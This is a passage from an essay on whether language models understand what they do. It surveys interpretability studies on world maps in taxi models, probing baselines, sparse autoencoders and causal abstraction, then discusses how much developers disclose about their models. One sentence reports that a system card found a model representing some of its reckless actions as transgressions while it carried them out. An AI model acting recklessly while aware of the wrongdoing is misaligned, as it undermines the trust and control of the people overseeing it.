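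Another of their tests avoids this problem. A model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a separate query whether the text fitted the concept. If a model misunderstood the concept consistently, its two answers would match. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time, while those of o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, conflicted less than 2% of the time. In a related test, a Claude model correctly concluded that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer.

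Queloz and Beckmann object that there is something behind the façade. GPT-4o could state the rule and use it to spot a bad rhyme, and failed only to follow it while writing. These abilities usually go together in people, but separate mechanisms may handle them in a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 correctly but gave a false account of its method. The rhyme experiment shows that being able to define something is weak evidence of being able to use it, but it can't show why GPT-4o wrote "soft".

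### A lost taxi with a good map

Researchers have traced another well-known failure to its cause. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and turns such as "N NW NE E", without a map. One model learned from 91 million random walks through the streets, and almost all its turns were legal.

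But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They also added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors could not explain the impossible streets. The model's performance also fell when they repeatedly forced it off course. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

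Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same random-walk model. The model's activations contain a direction for each of about 4,500 intersections. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could use its direction to detect the taxi at least 90% of the times it was there.

To check that the model uses this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi reached the first intersection, they subtracted its direction from the activations and added the second's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model made the move that would have been right from the second intersection. It never made that move without the edit, and made it only 8% of the time when they used random intersections instead.

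The model also represents how the streets connect. When Beckmann and colleagues placed the taxi at an intersection in this way and gave it a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection strengthened most for 77% of streets. Another part of the activations indicates which way the destination lies. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but struggled to reach distant places.

The model failed because it lost track of the taxi's position. The internal directions that represent thousands of intersections mostly lie in a space of 244 dimensions, so they overlap and interfere with one another. This normally does little harm because the signal for the taxi's true position is much stronger than the interference. But in Vafa and colleagues' mapping test, the shortest route was typically 32 moves, while training trips started only nine moves from the destination. When the taxi had driven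 for a long time and was still far from its destination, the true signal weakened and the interference grew. The signal for a wrong intersection could then become the strongest, and the model might output a turn that was legal there but not where the taxi was. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of trips with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

They also re-examined a test in which two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A model that tracks its position should allow the same continuations after both, but this one often didn't. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign that the model did not represent the two positions as the same. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 such pairs and found that the activations put both routes at the correct intersection in every case, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. *Next-Latent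 Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already limited its version of the taxi tests to trips that needed no more planning than those in training, so that planning failures would not be mistaken for faults in the map.

Vafa and colleagues were largely right about their other two models, which had learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes, since only 13% and 17% of intersections in those models met the 90% standard. The random-walk model's map is accurate, but it is not much use if the model keeps losing track of its position. By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, the model does not understand what it is doing when it makes those illegal turns, even though it has much of what it would need to understand.

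### Silent, outvoted or out of time

The taxi model misapplied a sound mechanism. As in the word problem about apples and pears, a sound mechanism can also stay inactive or be overridden by worse ones. Queloz and Beckmann add that a model may lack a sound mechanism altogether, or have too little room to compute the answer.

Their example of outvoting comes from work by Kim, Valentino and Freitas on syllogisms. The argument "all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" is valid in traditional logic, which assumes that some apples exist. The researchers found a circuit that correctly assesses such arguments by their form, but other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible and can override it. The model is therefore less likely to accept this argument than one whose conclusion is that apples are fruits. People make the same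 kind of mistake, and we don't usually infer that they have no grasp of logic.

Queloz and Beckmann also cite work by Rai and colleagues on a simpler task, balancing parentheses. Some models failed almost every time because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When the researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. The original scores alone would not have revealed that the models had a working method.

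The best evidence of dormant abilities comes from comparing reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, with the base models that developers made them from. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in this written reasoning into a few kinds of move, such as checking a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a direction that makes the base model produce that move. They then gave the base model maths problems. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activations to pick a move and steered the base model towards it.

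One base model with 32 billion weights solved 69.5% of a set of school maths problems without steering and 95.5% with it, while the matching reasoning model solved 97.2%. The researchers steered only about 12% of the base model's tokens. Across three sets of problems and four pairs of models, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models. Steering in random directions, tested on two of the pairs, made the base models worse. These base models could already make most of the reasoning moves but didn't make them at the right time.

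All four of those reasoning models learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. Four others learned by imitating reasoning written by another model, and steering closed only 11% of the gap for them. Venhoff and colleagues think that imitation teaches moves the base model lacks, though they acknowledge that their method may have failed to find them. Even in the successful cases, the reasoning model determined the timing of each move, and the directions came from training on its output, so the base model may have gained some of its skill from the reasoning model. Dormant ability explains some of the base models' failures, but the title *Base Models Know How to Reason* is too general.

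Too little computation is the easiest cause of failure to test for. A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token, so a model that must answer at once may be unable to finish a calculation it could do in several steps. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon groups of closely related elementary questions and counted a group as passed only if the model got every question right on repeated tries. On maths and symbol tasks, it passed 55% of groups when they set it to think briefly and 97.5% when they let it think at length. The weights were the same, so the low score did not mean the model lacked the ability. On questions about images, longer thinking raised the score only from 67% to 70%, so those failures must have another cause.

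The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, who draw attention to this limit, warn against anthropocentric bias, the habit of judging a model by what the same behaviour would mean in a person. Someone who can't do long multiplication in their head in a second may still understand it, so we let them work it out on paper, but a model that has to answer immediately can't write out its working.

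However, a defender could use this list to excuse any mistake. The claim that a model understands but another mechanism overrode its understanding has little support unless researchers find the overridden mechanism. They have found it for syllogisms, parentheses and the taxi but, as far as these studies show, not for GPT-4o's rhyme.

### Right answers from bad methods

Success can be just as misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

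Their shortest-route taxi model is a real example. It found the shortest route on 97% of trips it had not seen in training, yet it is one of the two models with poor maps. When the researchers replaced just 1% of its turns with random legal ones, only 69% of its routes were valid, and at 10% only 8% were. The random-walk model had a better map, although it would look worse on ordinary trips because it wandered and often overshot its destination. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were random.

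Othello-GPT shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves on two versions of the model. The version trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

According to Queloz and Beckmann, Eshuijs and colleagues traced the film-review classifier's reliance on actors' names to attention heads that used the name to push the classification toward positive or negative before the network had fully processed the review. Certain actors' names happened to appear mostly in positive or mostly in negative reviews, so this shortcut would work well on a test drawn from the same data.

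Each of these models did well on cases that resembled its training data and badly when an incidental pattern in that data no longer held. Even a high score on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Success on problems that can't be solved with familiar patterns would be better evidence.

### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026 AI began to solve problems of that kind. By June, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *On hope*, was mocking readers who still denied that AI had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, his post *The Mathocalypse* discussed OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so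 almost certainly no fast method can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Kelly and colleagues also cite a computer-checked proof, from November, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

Recall can't explain these results, because the proofs did not exist when the models were trained. A machine like Block's could produce them only if its programmers had already thought of them. Blind trial and error can't explain them either, even with a program that checks every attempt. If a proof took 1,000 steps and each step offered only ten options, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences to try. The system can find the few that work only if something in it responds to how mathematical facts depend on one another.

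Shortcuts are also much less likely to produce a correct proof than a correct one-word answer. The film classifier could classify a review correctly for a bad reason, but every step of a proof has to be right. This makes original proofs the best behavioural evidence so far for what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding.

The proofs don't show which mechanisms produced them, or how much was due to the model rather than to repeated attempts and automatic checking. They also come from mathematics, the subject in which grounding matters least. Nobody learns what a prime number is by looking at one, so a sceptic like Bender or Harnad could accept that a model understands number theory and still deny that it knows what a coconut is. The proofs are more encouraging for Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that meaning lies mainly in the relations between concepts.

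### Right once and right every time

Models that can help prove famous conjectures still sometimes miscount mugs in a picture. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in each group test the same skill but vary the names, layout or details. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, giving sixteen correct answers in all.

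| Model | Single answers right | Groups with at least one right answer in 16 | Groups with all 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

Part of the drop in the last column occurs because small error rates add up over sixteen answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong on nearly every try.

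Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. Their best evidence is that most failures are isolated. In 61% to 85% of the groups where one of the top twelve models made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly all six times. But different models often make mistakes on the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. This may mean that the models' ability is narrower than the group's name suggests, such as being able to count mugs only when they don't overlap.

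About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so they are weak evidence about whether models understand text. About 8% are more relevant. In these, the model gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle even though the question had changed a crucial detail, or it accepted a false premise. The model seems to have relied on memory over what the question said, but the answers alone don't show whether it missed the changed detail or registered it and still answered from memory.

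The test is also harsh on models. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the scores don't represent everyday use. People make mistakes on such questions too. Working alone with pen and paper, they got 80% of the original candidate questions right, and still only 91% after the researchers dropped every question that more than one of four people missed. If people's mistakes were random, someone who scored 91% would get sixteen answers in a row right about one time in five. Nobody tested people on runs of sixteen, but people can understand easy questions and still occasionally get them wrong.

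Which tasks models find hard is more informative than how often they fail. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Mancoridis and colleagues' warning about exams therefore applies to failures as well as successes. A model that passes a hard exam may lack the easier skills we would expect in a person, and one that fails an easy question may still have harder skills.

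### What behaviour alone can establish

Testers can learn a lot about a model without examining its internals. Giving it new problems can rule out recall of memorized answers. The model may be using a shortcut if its answer changes when an irrelevant detail, such as an actor's name, is changed, or stays the same when a change to a relevant detail should alter it. Asking the model to define a concept, use it and check its own work shows whether these abilities go together.

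Such tests can narrow down the cause of a failure. If the model succeeds when it can do more computation before answering, it failed because it had too little. If it succeeds when the question is worded differently, it probably already had the mechanism it needed. But if it keeps failing, the mechanism may be missing, overridden by others or misapplied, and more wrong answers won't show which. These causes need different remedies. The taxi model, for example, would need a better way to track its position rather than a new map.

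That may not matter to someone who only has to decide whether to rely on a model. A record of its errors under realistic conditions is useful whatever causes them, as long as new cases resemble the ones already tested. Vafa and colleagues' tests showed that nobody should trust the random-walk taxi model on long detours. The researchers' only mistake was to infer from its routes that it had no accurate map.

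## How far can findings about a model's insides be trusted?

Nobody could have discovered the taxi model's map by watching its routes, so the evidence for the map depends on the methods Beckmann and colleagues used to look inside the model. Methods like theirs can also give convincing results when there is nothing to find. "Disclosed" here means discovered by researchers, and finding a mechanism for semantic understanding is weak evidence that it exists if the same method would have found one in a network that understands nothing.

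Neuroscientists encountered this problem in 2009, when Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found places in the salmon's brain where activity correlated with the emotional scenes. A scanner divides a brain into thousands of small volumes, and if each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, many will pass.

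Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar cases from research on neural networks. They use "dead salmon" to mean a case where a complete analysis explains a system that certainly contains no relevant mechanism. Such systems are easy to make, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. In their simplest example, they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomised copy of BERT, an early language model from Google. Several directions in its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe (a small classifier that reads information from activations) predicted this better than chance.

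Correcting for the number of tests removes correlations like these, but it doesn't fully solve the problem with probes. A random network still gives each word its own arbitrary vector, and its layers scramble those vectors without erasing them. A probe can therefore learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews. The information in the activations came straight from the input, and the probe, not the network, learned to judge reviews.

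### A fairer comparison than guessing

The obvious remedy is to compare a trained network with random ones as well as with guessing. Researchers put B random networks through the same analysis and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

A low p means the trained network's score would be surprising if training had made no difference. With only 20 random networks, p can fall to 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the check need not take much computation.

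Méloux and colleagues compared a trained BERT with 100 random networks on three probing tasks. On the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random networks. Someone who compared BERT only with guessing would have concluded that every layer represents sentiment. On parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

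The third task concerns a more famous claim, that language models contain a map of the world. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from models' activations. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model. The vectors from its lookup table, before any layer processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After passing through layers with random weights, they accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

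The model may still have learned the map, because the lookup table in this comparison came from training and presumably reflects the similar ways people write about neighbouring places. The comparison shows only that the layers above the table add little. To find out whether training produced the map at all, researchers would have to randomise the table too. A finding can pass one of these baselines and fail the other, so its interpretation depends on which one the study used.

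### Tidy labels for an untrained network

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people or other models then label, have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with three random versions: the models before training, copies with every weight replaced by noise of a similar size, and copies with every weight replaced except those in the input and output tables. As a control, they also gave the trained models a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a stable representation.

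They then picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote a description of each feature based on texts that activated it. Using only that description, the model then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of examples had activated the feature. In the larger models, descriptions scored about as well for features from random networks as for features from trained ones. The control scored close to chance.

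The features suggest why. One feature in an untrained network activated on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. A feature in another random network activated on "Stark" in the city of Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. The Llama model described this feature as being about people or things "possessing or having authority over something". Any network can have features like these, because each token starts from its own vector, but a label that sounds like a concept can hide that the feature detects only a token.

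Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. In random networks, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. So training does produce more abstract features, but the average quality of the descriptions doesn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues say they have not shown sparse autoencoders to be useless.

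Their result suggests a way to judge the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" also activated on text in Korean and Greek and on photographs, and an untrained network has nothing that would connect those inputs. This is stronger evidence than the label, which proves little by itself. The feature for errors in code is perhaps a clearer case, because it activated on "rihgt" in a program but not in walking directions, while a detector for that misspelling would have activated on both.

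### A map that fits almost any algorithm

Researchers often answer such criticisms with evidence from interventions. They accept that a probe may learn the task by itself, but argue that if changing the activations changes the output just as some algorithm predicts, the network is running that algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) turns this idea into a formal theory, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the idea fails if researchers may interpret the activations in any way they like.

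In one test, the model might read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and then have to complete "Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other person. If you replace this variable's value with its value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver, the algorithm's answer changes from Juana to Kristi.

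To test whether a network follows a given algorithm, the researchers train a map that converts the network's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between two sentences, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish running. The score is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. With a flexible enough map, the score was 100% even for networks with random weights, which had not learned to complete the sentences.

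They can reach this score because even random layers preserve the words of the sentence. A flexible map can use this information to identify both sentences, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and set the activations so that the remaining layers only have to output that answer.

Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map always exists under five assumptions. The two strongest are that every layer preserves all the information in the input, and that at every layer each possible output can result from some set of activations. The others are that the inputs can in principle be listed, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, and that the network solves the task. The random networks did not even meet the last assumption.

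The result is less sweeping in practice, because the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored low. They also tested a small network that compares two pairs of vectors and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. For one of three candidate algorithms, even the flexible map scored about 50%, no better than chance, which they attribute to the map's limited capacity.

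The usual defence is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't do much computation of their own. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model got better at the task, whereas the most flexible map scored near 100% from the start. This suggests that the linear map detects something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but admit they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may do part of the task themselves.

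A linear test can also miss a mechanism that exists. Linear probes seemed to show that Othello-GPT had no usable representation of the board, until Nanda and colleagues labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This creates a dilemma, because a method permissive enough to avoid such misses may find a mechanism that isn't there.

### Two explanations, one network

More than one explanation can fit the evidence, even when the network is trained and the method is strict. Statisticians call a question identifiable if enough evidence of the relevant kind would leave only one answer. Méloux and colleagues give a tiny example in which the usual evidence about circuits leaves several possible answers.

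Suppose a network has to report whether a door is open. It makes two internal copies of the input, A and B, each 1 if the door is open and 0 if closed. It answers "open" if either copy is 1. One researcher sets B to 0, sees that the network still answers correctly every time, and concludes that the network reads its answer from A. Another sets A to 0 and concludes that it reads its answer from B. Each has found a circuit that can do the whole task on its own. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

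What does help is forcing one copy to the wrong value while the door is closed:

| Intervention while the door is closed | The network's answer | Prediction if it reads only A | Prediction if it reads only B | Prediction if it reads both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
| Set B to 1 | Open | Closed | Open | Open |

Only the last explanation matches both rows. Finding it was easy because we knew where the two copies were. In a large network, nobody knows that in advance, and a second route may matter only in certain contexts.

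In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and three co-authors searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, including some for random networks. Many circuits remained even after they kept only the accurate ones that were as small as possible. The many circuits that Chen and colleagues later found for choosing between John and Mary may be a large-scale example of this.

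Powerful probes and flexible maps allow too many explanations, which researchers can address by restricting what counts as an explanation. Redundant routes need a different remedy because they are a property of the network itself, and no restriction on explanations will remove them. For these, researchers need more varied interventions, or they should report every explanation that still fits.

This weakens claims to have found *the* mechanism behind a behaviour much more than claims to have found *a* mechanism. Finding a mechanism is often enough for the question of understanding. Under Queloz and Beckmann's definition, a model understands what it is doing if sound circuitry controls the output, even if other sound circuitry could have produced the same output. But researchers do have to show that the circuit controls the output when the rest of the network is running, and its success in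 isolation does not establish that.

### What attribution graphs leave out

An explanation can also be correct but cover very little. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. Even in those cases, pruning a graph typically loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explained, and nobody can interpret the error nodes.

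The Dallas and preeclampsia cases therefore show that Haiku sometimes works through an intermediate step, but not how often. It would be a mistake to assume that Haiku handles the other three-quarters of prompts the same way. Circuits found by other methods are also incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain. The unexplained part may well include unusual cases, which are often the ones where we most want to know whether a model understands.

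### Tests that an artefact would fail

The best protection against a misleading finding is to test a prediction that the method had no chance to fit. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make interventions succeed, so success on similar examples was weak evidence. Li and colleagues trained their Othello probes only to read the board, so that training did not reward edits that produced the right moves. They also tested edits on boards that no legal game can reach, which was a demanding held-out test.

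Predictions should also be specific. Almost any large change to a model's activations will change its output, so predicting only that the output will change is a very weak test. Predicting that Llama will answer 14 is a much stronger test because it could more easily turn out wrong. A specific prediction is also useful when it fails. For example, Haiku answered 91 instead of the expected 92, which exposed a gap in the account of how it adds.

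Interventions need baselines too. Moving the taxi's internal position would have proved much less without Beckmann and colleagues' finding that random intersections rarely produced the predicted turn.

Barez and colleagues combine such checks into a framework with five standards. An explanation should be faithful, meaning that the components it treats as important have large effects when researchers intervene on them. It should cover most of the behaviour. It should be stable when researchers repeat the analysis with a different random seed or reword the prompts. The components should cause the behaviour, and the explanation should help people predict what the model will do.

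For causal responsibility, two of their measures are

necessity = 1 − (score without the components) / (normal score)

sufficiency = (score with only the components) / (normal score)

In Feucht and colleagues' study of addition in Llama, disabling 28 neurons in one layer cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, which gives a necessity of about 0.75. Disabling all the other neurons in that part of the layer left accuracy at 86%, which gives a sufficiency of about 0.91 within that part. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing such scores with those for random sets of components of the same size.

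These measures still need some judgement. If a model that chooses between two names loses the ability completely, it will still be right half the time by chance, so the necessity score will be only about 0.5. A third measure, specificity, rewards components that affect the target behaviour and little else. Llama's neurons would score lower on it if months and weekdays counted as separate behaviours, even though the use of the same neurons for both is the best evidence that Llama has a general procedure. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five standards takes considerable resources. The tests with human readers are especially slow.

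### How tidy should the answer be?

People disagree about this evidence partly because they have different expectations about what a mechanism should look like. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued that language models can teach linguists something about language. The philosopher Raphaël Millière replied that they undersold what research on model internals could contribute. In his view, such research can test "in unprecedented detail, which algorithms statistical learners converge on".

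Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, share his enthusiasm but doubt that the answers will be as clear-cut. They cite Sutter and colleagues to warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. They also reject the strict standard that a model is competent in a language only if it contains a circuit that implements some rule exactly. Brains are distributed and approximate too, so people would also fail that standard.

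They are right about the standard, and their point applies equally to understanding. Haiku's estimate of 36 + 59 is part of a mechanism even though it is rough. But accepting "shades of gray", as they suggest, could make it too easy to excuse a failed prediction. A description of an approximate mechanism should still predict roughly what will happen when researchers change that mechanism, and do so better than a random alternative.

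### Which findings hold up best

The findings about the small network that adds modulo 113 are the best supported. Nanda and colleagues can write its procedure as formulas, and its predictions improved when they removed everything except the five circles. That improvement would be very surprising if the circles were an artefact.

Nonlinear probes recovered the board far better from Othello-GPT than from an untrained network, so this finding passes the test that BERT's sentiment finding failed. Edits to the model's internal board worked even for impossible positions, and a second team later found the same board with simpler probes. The taxi model's map also passed a comparison with random interventions, though in fewer trials.

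In Jin and Rinard's robot study, comparisons with baselines support one finding but undermine another. Probes for the robot's current position did worse when the commands had invented meanings, which suggests that the model had done some of the interpreting. But probes for its future positions did worse than a much simpler baseline, which assumed that the robot would stay as it was.

Among full-sized language models, Llama's addition is the best-supported procedure, since activations from one kind of problem gave predictable answers when placed in another. The J-space experiments are strengthened by hundreds of trials and a comparison with the rest of each representation, which had much less effect. The features in Claude 3 Sonnet are good evidence that training produces abstract representations, but the steering results come from a handful of chosen examples. The evidence from Haiku's attribution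 graphs is also selective, since swaps often produced the predicted answer, but only on prompts where the method had already worked.

The best-tested mechanisms are mostly for arithmetic and board games, where researchers know the right answer at every step and can say exactly what an intervention should do. They can rarely do this for ordinary language. One exception is Scott and colleagues' work on ambiguous words, where swapping activations worked across many pairs of meanings in three models. This is solid evidence that models use context to settle what a word means, although that is only a small part of understanding a story.

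## What do developers keep undisclosed, and what does that prevent anyone from knowing?

Most people use models that only the owners can look inside, which adds another obstacle to answering the question. "Disclosed" here means published by the developer or open to outside checking, rather than discovered by researchers. "Understanding" still means semantic understanding.

### What the companies publish

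In 2020 OpenAI published the design of GPT-3, including its 96 layers and 175 billion weights, but it withheld such details for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as transformer-style, trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token and then trained further on human feedback. Beyond that, it doesn't disclose how big the model is or how OpenAI designed it, what computers and how much computation the training took, or how OpenAI assembled the data and trained the model on it. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. It also said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

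The competitive reason is easy to believe, but the strength of the safety reason depends on what the company is keeping secret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If so, OpenAI has good reason to encrypt the saved weights, as it does, and not to let anyone download them. Disclosing the number of layers would not give anyone a way to attack a computer. A defender of secrecy can reply that design details help rivals build equally dangerous models. Anthropic raises a related concern in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, where it explains that it restricts Fable's help with building advanced language models because other developers might create systems with similar risks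 and weaker safeguards.

These cards contain very little about how the companies built the models. In the section on data and training, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra learned from diverse, filtered datasets and that reinforcement learning taught it to reason before it answers, but gives neither its architecture nor its size. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of internet text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the two Claude models' size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in this part of the card for the 5.2 versions, which came out that November.

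Google has disclosed a little more. It identifies its Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixtures of experts, in which a routing step sends each token through only a few of many parallel components. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also says that it provides more essential information than earlier cards.

Anthropic's card does describe what the company's researchers found in the model's activations, including signs that the model represents some of its reckless actions as transgressions while it carries them out. So a company can publish findings about a model's internal representations and still keep the design secret. But Anthropic chose these analyses to assess safety, and they don't address whether the model understands an ordinary story.

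### The transparency index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. They scored an average of 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives the average as 40.69.

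The fall is partly due to the researchers making the test harder by replacing many indicators and tightening others. But some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Four of the indicators concern the model itself. They cover its basic properties, a detailed description of its architecture, any other models it derives from, and the time and computation it needs for a standard task. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored on none of the four. (Midjourney makes image generators, so five of these companies matter here.)

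A company could disclose some information and still score zero, because credit for basic properties required it to disclose the model's input and output types, size, components and architecture. Google got no credit for naming the general design of Gemini 2.5, the model that the researchers scored. The scores are also a year old. Stanford CRFM (2025) assessed OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4, and newer models have since replaced both.

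The index's 100 indicators cover data, hardware, water use, whistleblowers and much else, but not the representations or procedures that training produced. IBM could therefore have earned its score of 95, the highest in the index's history, without identifying a single feature or circuit in its model.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document more than most companies disclose voluntarily. They must record a model's architecture and number of weights, its training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the type and origin of the data. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Businesses that build products on the model are entitled to a shorter set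 of documents. The public gets a summary of the training content, written to the AI Office's template.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them with fines. Developers of free and open-source models must still publish the summary, but they don't have to prepare the technical files unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

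European officials can learn things about a closed model that scientists can't. But this information would not tell them whether the model understands anything, because a developer can fully describe how it built a model without knowing about any of the circuits inside it.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. These are the top brackets on the form, so the true figures could be far higher. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it lists only types of sites, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services.

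The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. It gave a C to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemma 4 family. The main reason was that Google answered in general terms where the template asks for detail.

### Open weights without open data

Releasing a model's weights evidently doesn't commit a company to disclosing its training data. Anyone can download and inspect the open-weight Gemma 4 models, but AIAL found that Google's summary of their training data barely differs from the one for Gemini 3 Pro, whose weights Google has not released.

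Google is typical in this respect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release their weights, but they scored below average in the transparency index, at 32 and 26. One exception Mozilla describes is a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

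Researchers who have only a model's weights can run it on any text, read its activations and change them. They can also change what the model learns if they have the training data and code. Li and colleagues did this by removing a quarter of all possible games from Othello-GPT's training, and Nanda and colleagues could watch a rule for addition form because they had trained the network themselves. Nobody outside Meta can repeat Llama's training without the texts about calendars, even though the weights have been public for years.

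### What each kind of access allows

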